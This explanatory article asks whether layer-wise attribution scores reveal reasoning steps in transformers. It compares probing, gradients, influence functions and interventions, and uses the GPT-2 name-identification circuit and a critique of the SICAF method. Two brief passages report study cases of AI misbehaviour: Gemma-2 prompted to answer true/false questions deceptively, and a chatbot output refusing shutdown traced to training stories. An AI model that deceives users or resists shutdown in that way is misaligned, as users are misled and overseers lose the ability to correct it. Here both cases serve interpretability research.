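# Can layer-by-layer attribution show the reasoning steps inside a transformer?

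## What attribution scores measure and what a reasoning step would be

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. These models predict the next piece of a text, and they can often answer a question that a person would solve in several steps without writing any steps down. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network between the question and the answer. They often use attribution scores, numbers that represent how much credit a token, layer or component gets for the model's output. Some researchers compute these scores layer by layer and read the pattern as a set of reasoning steps. For example, Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits*, use such scores to infer a "reasoning tree" that the small language model GPT-2 follows. Whether that kind of inference is sound depends on what the scores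 measure and on what a model would have to do for the tree to describe it correctly.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its contribution to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step):

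h(ℓ) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the vector for the token itself, and the other terms come from the two kinds of component in each layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, and each head gives the positions available to it weights that sum to one. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks inside each layer) work on one position at a time, and much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in them. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

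This copying makes it harder to score tokens at each layer. Hou and Castanon (2023) point out in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* that a position corresponds to a single input token only before the first layer. If a chart shows high credit for "Dallas" at layer 20, that credit belongs to the vector at that position, which by then may carry a good deal of information about other words.

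### Five kinds of score

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they attribute a model's behavior to parts of the input, training examples, or components of the model. The same few techniques recur in all three groups, so it is easy to forget that the groups measure different things. Five families of methods matter for claims about reasoning steps.

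| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | From which earlier positions does a head copy, and in what proportions? |
| Gradient | If this value moved very slightly, how fast would the output move? |
| Training influence | If this example counted for slightly more in training, how would the model's loss change? |
| Direct contribution | How far does this component's own addition to the residual stream raise the answer's score, leaving aside anything later layers do with it? |
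| Intervention effect | If a researcher removes or replaces this value, how does the output change? |

The model already computes attention weights, but they show where information came from, not whether it affected the output. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked Phi-3.5-mini for a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 favoured seemingly unrelated text. Averaging over heads combines these patterns, and in their tests such averages were often quite inaccurate as attribution scores. They therefore deleted random parts of the text, measured the effect on the output, and used the results to learn how much to rely on each head. Attention gave reliable scores after this calibration against interventions.

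Gradients fail in a different way, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-input function. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it alone produced the output. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between input and baseline. The scores add up to the change in output from baseline to input.

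Training influence differs from the other scores. Zhang, Hu and Wang use a version called self-influence, −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x), where L(x) is the model's loss on an example x, ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. It estimates how the loss on x would change if x had more weight in training. That change in weight would produce a model with slightly different parameters, so the score does not describe how the present model gets from a prompt to an answer.

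Because the final vector is the sum of terms given above, the score of the answer token splits into one direct contribution per component. These contributions leave out indirect effects. A reasoning step acts indirectly, by supplying an intermediate result for a later layer to use, so the component that performs it may have a direct contribution near zero. Intervention effects include the indirect routes, but measuring them requires rerunning the model for every change. Ablation removes a value, while activation patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input.

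### What it means to follow a reasoning tree

A reasoning tree is a diagram of a solution. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) gives a formal version in which the leaves are premises from a collection of statements, the inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and the root is the final conclusion. Each step leads from several premises to one conclusion. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one leaf is that Dallas is in Texas and another is that the capital of Texas is Austin. The inner node is "Texas" and the root is "Austin".

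In that 2022 work, a model writes its intermediate conclusions as sentences that anyone can check. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, propose the stronger hypothesis that a model has such a tree implicitly inside it even when it writes nothing down. A model follows the Dallas tree if something inside it represents Texas, it computed this from the mention of Dallas, and it used the result to arrive at Austin. Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, a model might have memorised that questions about Dallas and capitals end in "Austin", and its representation of Texas might become active only because Texas is associated with those words.

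### Decodable, credited, used

Researchers usually try to support such a claim with one of three findings. A value is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, can recover it. A location receives credit if some attribution score for it is high. A value is used if changing it changes the answer in the way the tree predicts. Only the third finding is direct evidence of whether the model relies on the step, and neither of the other two implies the third.

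*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a small network to prove that a probe can recover a value the network doesn't use to produce its output. The network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and has three inner units, which hold x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly, so an investigator could easily and wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

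Larger networks behave similarly. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge the logical relation between two sentences full of quantifiers and negations. The training data came from a tree-shaped procedure. Probes recovered one intermediate result of that procedure, the relation between the two object phrases, at almost every location tested. But when the team swapped internal values between inputs, only a few of those locations affected the answer as the tree predicts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models (2026)* reports a milder case in Qwen3 14B. Relations such as parent and child categories were often reasonably easy to decode, but the directions that carried them only weakly influenced the model's word predictions.

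Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared decoding, credit and use within one model. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked its 16,384 features once by alignment with a truth probe and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, well above the 0.61 expected by chance, but 88 features in each list were missing from the other.

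The team then tested how removing features changed the answers. Removing features from both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the team chose features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap between the shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2 per cent against 8.5, so the probe-only features also affect the answers. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, which looks more like a loss of evidence for "True" than random damage.

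Looking for reasoning steps only where a probe succeeds can also lead to the wrong layers. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a transformer that counts shapes in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from any single shape's position with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those positions did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but patching one shape's position could change the answer from 1 to 2.

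### Two programs with the same scores

A small example shows why credit is also insufficient. One program computes (a + b)c by adding and then multiplying. Another computes ac + bc by multiplying twice and then adding. Let a = 3, b = 4 and c = 2.

| | (a + b)c | ac + bc |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results | 7 | 6 and 8 |
| Output | 14 | 14 |
| Gradients for a, b, c | 2, 2, 7 | 2, 2, 7 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero | 3, 4, 7 | 3, 4, 7 |
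| Drop in output when a, b or c alone becomes 0 | 6, 8, 14 | 6, 8, 14 |
| Output after setting the inner sum a + b to 10 | 20 | no such value to set |

Raising a or b by one unit raises the output by c, which is 2, and raising c by one unit raises it by a + b, which is 7. The 7 equals the first program's intermediate result, but it doesn't show that a program computed that result, because c gets the same score in the second program, which never adds 3 and 4. In the second program, c affects the output by two routes with slopes 3 and 4, and the gradient calculation adds them.

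A different choice of input gradient would not help. The programs compute the same function, so any score that depends only on how outputs vary with inputs must be the same for each. Sundararajan and colleagues made this a formal requirement, called implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should get identical attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds the reason that scores might otherwise carry information about details such as the architecture. This requirement is sensible for dividing credit among inputs. But a reasoning tree is a claim about the implementation, and a score that meets the requirement cannot distinguish networks that compute the same function through different trees. Some methods do not meet it, including DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards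 through the layers using their own rules. Their scores can differ between equivalent networks, but a difference alone does not reveal which tree either network follows.

Scores on inner nodes reveal more, because the two programs have different inner nodes. If we multiply each inner value by its gradient, the first program has one node with a credit of 14, while the second has two, with credits of 6 and 8. But an investigator studying a real network sees the credits without the labels. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One inner unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated gradients assign 7 to each, even though the units have different premises and mean different things. Geiger and colleagues stress that the method is working correctly here. A single number per location can show how much the location matters, but not what it holds or where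 that came from.

Changing the inner value is more revealing. If a node holds a + b and the program then multiplies it by c, setting the node to 10 must give 20 when c is 2. In a real network nobody knows in advance which vector stands for 10, so researchers run the network on an input where a + b is 10, copy the vector at the suspected location, and paste it into the original run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention and illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. On the input (1, 2, 3) the output is 6. Suppose a researcher then pastes in the vector from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds the whole total, the output should be 15, and if the network ignores the location, the output should stay at 6.

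A single swap could give the right result by luck, and the full claim covers every pair of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) works through a hand-built network for a tree with two inner nodes and four inputs, each with three possible values. Even for this small network, the definition covers 6,561 single swaps and 531,441 double swaps. Language models have too many possible swaps to test them all, so researchers can only test a sample.

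### Four tests for a claimed step

First, the evidence for a reasoning step should change when the problem changes in a way that alters the intermediate result but otherwise keeps the same wording. If "Dallas" scores high in the last layers whatever the question is, the score reflects the word, not a reasoning step. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which features that researchers had selected as signs of reasoning often turned out to track particular words.

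Attribution scores also need a baseline, because any set of scores forms some pattern, and a reader who expects a tree can usually find one. A baseline shows how much more of the tree appears in the trained model than in something that cannot be following the tree. Hou and colleagues compare their result with one from a model with random parameters, and Geiger and colleagues repeat their swaps on a BERT that had no training on the task. Barez and colleagues ask for comparisons with random sets of components of the same size and list missing baselines among the field's persistent problems.

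An intervention should also produce a specific new answer predicted in advance, because damage to any active part of a network will change some outputs. For example, Huang and Chang tested a counting model by taking the vector at one shape's position in an image with three shapes and patching it into an image with only that shape. If the position had held the total count, the answer should have become 3. It rose from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers and never reached 3, so the position influenced the answer but did not hold the total count.

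We still have to rule out other explanations, such as a memorised answer, a loose association between words, or a different tree with the same root. Hou and colleagues found that some puzzles in ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, had several annotated trees. They dropped those puzzles and, to avoid further ambiguity, kept only trees with at most one step, about 70 per cent of the data. A network can also use more than one mechanism at once. If it ran both arithmetic programs and averaged their results, setting the inner sum to 10 would give 17, halfway between the 20 of a network that relies on the sum and the 14 of one that ignores it. Partial effects are also usual in real models. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out a task, typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, so a second mechanism could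 explain some of the rest.

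## How GPT-2 picks the right name: steps established by intervention

The sentence "When Amy and Laura got a snack at the house ..." should continue with "Amy". To see this, a reader has to notice that "Laura" occurs twice and pick the other name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to trace the circuit that does this task, called indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Zhang, Hu and Wang later inferred a reasoning tree from self-influence scores on the same task, so the circuit is a useful check on their tree.

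Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

### The circuit

They propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they group into seven classes.

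| Class | Heads | Role in the Amy sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At "got", record that the word before was "Laura" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "Laura", find the first "Laura" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "Laura", find "got" through that record and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", read from the second "Laura" and turn the name movers away from the first |
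| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Amy" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the copying if the name movers are removed |

The S-inhibition heads affect the name movers by changing their queries. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the available positions, and how well they match determines how much of each position's value vector it copies. Changing a name mover's query therefore changes which name it copies.

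### Patching on the Amy sentence

To find these connections, Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with another from the same template that had three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Ruth got a snack at the house, Paul decided to give it to". The second sentence has the same grammar, but no name repeats, so nothing in it indicates that the answer is "Amy".

Suppose they want to know whether head 8.6 matters (head 6 of layer 8, counting from zero). With activation patching, they run the Amy sentence, replace the head's output at the final "to" with its output from the Tom sentence, and let everything later recompute. If the logit difference falls, the head matters, but the fall doesn't show which later component relied on it. Path patching tests a single connection. For the connection from 8.6 to the name movers' queries, it works as follows:

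1. Run both sentences and store the activations.
2. Run the Amy sentence with 8.6's output from the Tom sentence, keep every other head at its original output, and record the queries that the name movers would now compute.
3. Run the Amy sentence once more, insert only those queries, and measure the logit difference.

The team worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the output caused large drops in performance, so the team labelled these heads name movers. Their attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the team applied the heads' copying matrices to the vectors of various names. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team then found the S-inhibition heads by patching the name movers'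 queries, and the duplicate-token and induction heads by patching the S-inhibition heads' values.

The results so far show which heads matter and in what order. To learn what the S-inhibition heads pass on, the team replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences that differed from the original in one respect at a time. The table illustrates each change with the Amy sentence and gives the average result over the whole dataset.

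| Sentence that supplied the S-inhibition outputs | What differs | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| When Amy and Laura got …, Laura decided … | nothing | 3.55 |
| When Tom and Ruth got …, Ruth decided … | the name that repeats | 2.45 |
| When Laura and Amy got …, Laura decided … | where it first occurs | −0.99 |
| When Amy and Laura got …, Amy decided … | both | −3.16 |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that these heads pass on more than the name. "Laura" is the repeated name in both sentences, yet after the swap the model prefers "Laura" on average, because the name movers avoid the position where "Amy" stands. The results roughly fit the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The position signal comes from earlier heads. Patching the duplicate-token and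 induction heads with altered positions reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Altering only the name had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

The swap produces a specific new answer, as a test of a reasoning step should. It also shows that GPT-2 small mostly passes forward a pointer to where the repeated name first occurred, rather than "Laura is repeated", which a person would write as the inner node of the reasoning tree.

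*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives evidence that this step matters. It uses interchange interventions on heads at the last position to find the smallest set that reaches 0.9 on its measure of sufficiency. In GPT-2 small, that set is three of the four S-inhibition heads. No single head scores above 0.073, and the best pair scores 0.466.

### Three tests of the whole circuit

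Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26 heads account for the whole behaviour. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template. This mean ablation removes information that varies between sentences, such as which name repeats, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the next word is a name.

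The faithfulness test compares the circuit's logit difference with the full model's. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. But a circuit with only 13 of the heads did about as well, so the test doesn't single out one explanation. The test also left all the MLPs in place. When the team ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the MLPs do something necessary that the circuit doesn't explain.

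Completeness is a harder test. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and needs only one, a circuit containing just one of them would be perfectly faithful. But removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model would make the circuit fail while the model still worked. Wang and colleagues therefore require |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where ∖K means "with K removed". Their circuit did well when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads, and the 13-head circuit did much worse. But when they searched for damaging sets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing.

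The team tested the circuit for minimality, meaning that every head in it is needed. For each head, they looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head still changes the logit difference after K has been removed. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing the backup head 9.0 after its own set K lowers it from 0.45 to 0.41. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, at 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

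Wang and colleagues also used this account to make a correct prediction about new text. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Amy had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence was about the other person, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

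### When removing a component changes nothing

When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although these heads contribute most to the correct answer, because later heads started copying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives figures for one of these backups, head 10.6. In the intact model, it already attends to the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head stays near zero.

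So "removing it has no effect" does not imply "the model does not use it". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same problem with whole attention layers: a later layer appears to take over from an ablated one, and direct contributions and ablation effects then agree much less than one would expect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the discrepancy as

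self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 when it is gone, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it was usually partial and varied a great deal from one token to the next.

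Some of the repair is a side effect of the arithmetic rather than a safety mechanism. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the output then amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of the repair to this rescaling. In the name task, the negative name movers account for some of the rest. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that they single out the correct name because the name movers have already written it. Once the name movers are ablated, the negative heads have less to suppress. Rushing and Nanda also saw the backup heads copying names on other text, so these heads are not purely spares.

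Ablating one head at a time and keeping those with large effects can miss a reasoning step that has a substitute. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the name movers, does better because it holds the other heads fixed so they cannot compensate. Rushing and Nanda add that partial repair will rarely hide an important component, since a few components usually matter far more than the rest, but in the name task the repair is nearly complete.

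Earlier steps can have substitutes too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the task in six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It removed a small part of the internal state at the second occurrence of the repeated name, at the end of the sentence, or at both. In five of the models, removing either part alone left a discrimination score between 0.72 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, while removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less. In GPT-2 small, removing the part at the repeated name alone was enough.

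### Does the 87 per cent depend on how one ablates?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the faithfulness test with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of particular connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which better matches the circuit as described, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, or when they replaced outputs with those from a single other sentence instead of an average. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a much higher score than computing one percentage from the averages.

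Results for individual sentences also varied widely around the average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can match the model on average without working as the model does in either case.

A tiny transformer with a known program shows why there may be no neutral choice of ablation method. The program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. The connection therefore seems to belong in the circuit under the first method but not the second. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated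 from the ablation methodology".

Miller and colleagues do not conclude from this that circuits are meaningless. Mean ablation tests how the model picks a name given that it is going to output one, while zero ablation also tests how it knows that a name should come next. Both are reasonable questions, and researchers need to say which one they are asking. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) expected mean ablation and patching from another input to give similar results in practice. Miller and colleagues' data only partly support this, since the two methods differed significantly for ablating heads but not for ablating connections.

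A better defence of the name circuit is that its central claim, that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position, rests on swaps that reversed the answer, not on the 87 per cent. The criticism concerns which heads belong in the circuit and how much of the behaviour they cover. No choice of ablation baseline would explain why moving "Laura" to the other slot makes the model rank it above the other name.

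### Estimating patching effects with gradients

These experiments take a lot of compute. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small, and patching each one takes a separate run. Edge attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) developed it into a method for finding circuits.

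Take an edge from component u to a later component v. Let z be the output of u on the original sentence and z′ its output on the altered one. Patching the edge changes the input of v by z′ − z. If L is a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(patched) ≈ L(original) + (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, taken on the original sentence. The last term is the edge's score. Two forward passes supply z and z′ for every edge, and one backward pass supplies the gradients.

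The estimate is accurate only where the loss is nearly linear between the two values, and attention often is not. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that if only one key changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is nearly flat at both ends. If patching an edge moves s from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, and the edge gets almost no credit for removing most of the head's attention to that key.

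Kramár and colleagues describe a second way to miss an important component. Its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can nearly cancel, and then a small error in either estimate can reduce the estimated total to almost nothing. To deal with the flat regions, they recompute the attention weights exactly. To disturb the cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time. The estimate can also be too large. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that it overstated patching effects by about a factor of two and explained only 27 per cent of their variance. The estimate fails completely if the loss measures the distance between the patched model's predictions and the original ones, because before any patching that distance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

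Hanna and colleagues apply the idea of integrated gradients. They average the gradient over m blends of the two sentences' input embeddings (the vectors for the tokens before the first layer), so the score becomes

(z′ − z)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

where x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and altered sentences. They use m = 5. In the S-curve example, five such steps give −0.78 instead of −0.02, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradients at the midpoints of the steps, which would give −0.89. A real model is less tidy, because blending whole sentences moves every component at once and not just the edge in question.

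On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the averaged scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects. On subject–verb agreement, the plain method found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, while the averaged version did much better. But on the name task, both versions levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide what to patch first, then patching the top candidates.

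### Attribution without a second sentence

All of these methods need an altered sentence that lines up with the original token by token, and many prompts have no natural counterpart. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose a method that uses one forward pass, without patching or gradients. They observe that MLPs look up values by matching keys, much as attention heads do. Each neuron's input weights act as a key, and its activation determines how much of its output weights to add. With the attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from that pass, every match score splits into a sum of contributions from earlier components. The method can then trace credit for the answer back through those contributions to the input.

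To test the scores, Chen and colleagues took five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and removed components' contributions from the inputs of later attention layers or later MLPs. They then measured how much worse the models predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the increase in prediction error was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. This is good evidence that the scores find the components that matter most for prediction in general, but it doesn't show what those components compute.

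The test on the name circuit comes closer to showing reasoning steps. When the team traced credit back from the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1 among heads outside the first layer. Through the keys, their median rank was only 10, which matches Wang and colleagues' finding that S-inhibition heads act on the queries. The method also recovered the connections from duplicate-token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads, and from previous-token heads to induction heads. GPT-2 small uses a second known circuit to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. For each of four published claims about connections in that circuit, a component named in the claim ranked among the top four sources, again excluding the first layer.

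These results depend partly on earlier interventions. Chen and colleagues started from heads and followed routes that path patching had already identified, so the test shows that the scores agree with a known circuit, but not that they would have found it. They also had to leave out the first layer because its heads receive high credit on every prompt, whether or not a name repeats. They could see this only by comparing the results with those for three-name sentences, in which no name repeats. In those sentences, the known heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the rankings 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the first-layer heads kept their places. For layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop was only about 15 points, and some components outside the circuit dropped by as many as 19. The year task has no such matched control, so the method cannot separate heads that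 do that task from heads that are always active. Chen and colleagues therefore present their scores as a complement to intervention, useful for choosing which routes to test.

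## The reasoning tree inferred from self-influence scores

Path patching showed that GPT-2 small picks the right name largely by detecting which name occurs twice. Zhang and colleagues studied the same task with influence scores and reached a different account. Their method, the Self-Influence Circuit Analysis Framework (SICAF), finds a circuit and scores every token at every layer of that circuit. They interpret the changes in the scores as the "reasoning tree" that the model follows. Hou and colleagues had earlier proposed that language models contain such trees, and the SICAF paper cites their work as evidence that large models rely mainly on reasoning rather than memorisation.

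The paper's main example is "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to", which should continue with "Christina". The paper proposes that the model identifies "Christina" and "Amy" in the early layers, interprets "gave" and identifies Amy as the giver in the middle layers, and combines this information to infer the recipient in the final layers. Its evidence is the high score of "Christina" at layer 0 and the rising scores of "gave" and "Amy" in the final layers.

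### Finding the circuit

The team first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences from the name task. They then used edge attribution patching (EAP) and two variants, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL, to select between 30 and 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. EAP-IG averages the gradient over blends of the original and altered sentences. EAP-IG-KL does the same, but its loss measures how much patching changes the model's whole set of predictions.

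These versions found quite different circuits. With about 800 connections, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP never reached 0.6. With only 100 connections, the EAP-IG-KL circuit contained all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit Wang and colleagues found. The EAP circuit of that size contained no name movers, and even with 1,000 connections it was missing two of the three. Fine-tuning may have changed which heads matter, but the EAP circuit reproduces so little of the behaviour that it is weak evidence of how the model reasons.

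### The self-influence score

Influence functions are a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly. Training looks for parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over the training examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves to roughly

θ(ε) ≈ θ* − ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) determines which way the example pushes the parameters. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, a small move would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so H⁻¹ makes the step shorter there than in flat directions.

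Multiplying this step by the gradient of any second example gives the change in that example's loss. If the second example is z itself, the result is its self-influence:

self-influence(x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

For a model with one parameter, an example's self-influence score is −g²/h, where g is the gradient of the example's loss and h is the curvature of the training loss. A gradient of 2 and a curvature of 4 give a score of −1, so an extra weight of 0.01 would lower the example's own loss by about 0.01. At a minimum of the training loss, the score cannot be positive, because giving an example more weight cannot make the model fit it worse. All the scores in the paper's tables are positive, so Zhang and colleagues presumably left out the minus sign.

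SICAF computes the score separately for each layer and uses only the parameters in the circuit. Inverting H directly would still take far too much computation. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the inverse with a series, where I is the identity matrix:

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + (I − H)³ + …

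With one parameter and a curvature of 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. Each term requires only the product of H with a vector, which software can compute without storing H. With a curvature of 4, the terms are 1, −3, 9, …, and the sum diverges. Multiplying H by a small factor c before computing the series, and the result by c afterwards, fixes this. With c = 0.2, the series gives 1.25, and 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, the inverse of 4.

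Rescaling does not help if the curvature is negative. With h = −0.5, each term is larger than the one before for any positive c. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that negative curvature can occur because developers typically stop training before the model reaches a minimum. They replace H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant so that it has an inverse. SICAF's formula includes neither correction. SICAF's printed algorithm also computes H from the sentence it scores, but the derivation requires the average over the training data.

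### A question about training

Even if these approximations were exact, the score would still measure the effect of a change in training, whereas a reasoning tree describes how the current model gets from a prompt to an answer.

Self-influence can be completely unrelated to the model's reasoning steps. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the right answer, and let its loss be −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to the answer's score (its logit) is p − 1. If p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the slope shrinks tenfold. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it shrinks about a hundredfold if nothing else changes. Yet the model could take exactly the same steps in both cases. A word that is hard to predict can also produce a large gradient even if nothing the model computes there affects the answer.

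Grosse and colleagues used influence functions for their original purpose, to look for the training passages that most influenced a given output, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the output was a chatbot's refusal to be shut down, the most influential passage for the largest model came from a story in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the output.

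Even for this purpose, influence functions often predict poorly what retraining would do, because a large network has no unique best set of parameters and training usually stops before reaching one. Grosse and colleagues explain that the scores instead approximate a small adjustment that fits the example better while staying close to the current parameters and outputs. They therefore expect the method, which SICAF uses to explain a circuit, to miss large changes during training, such as "the formation of complex circuits".

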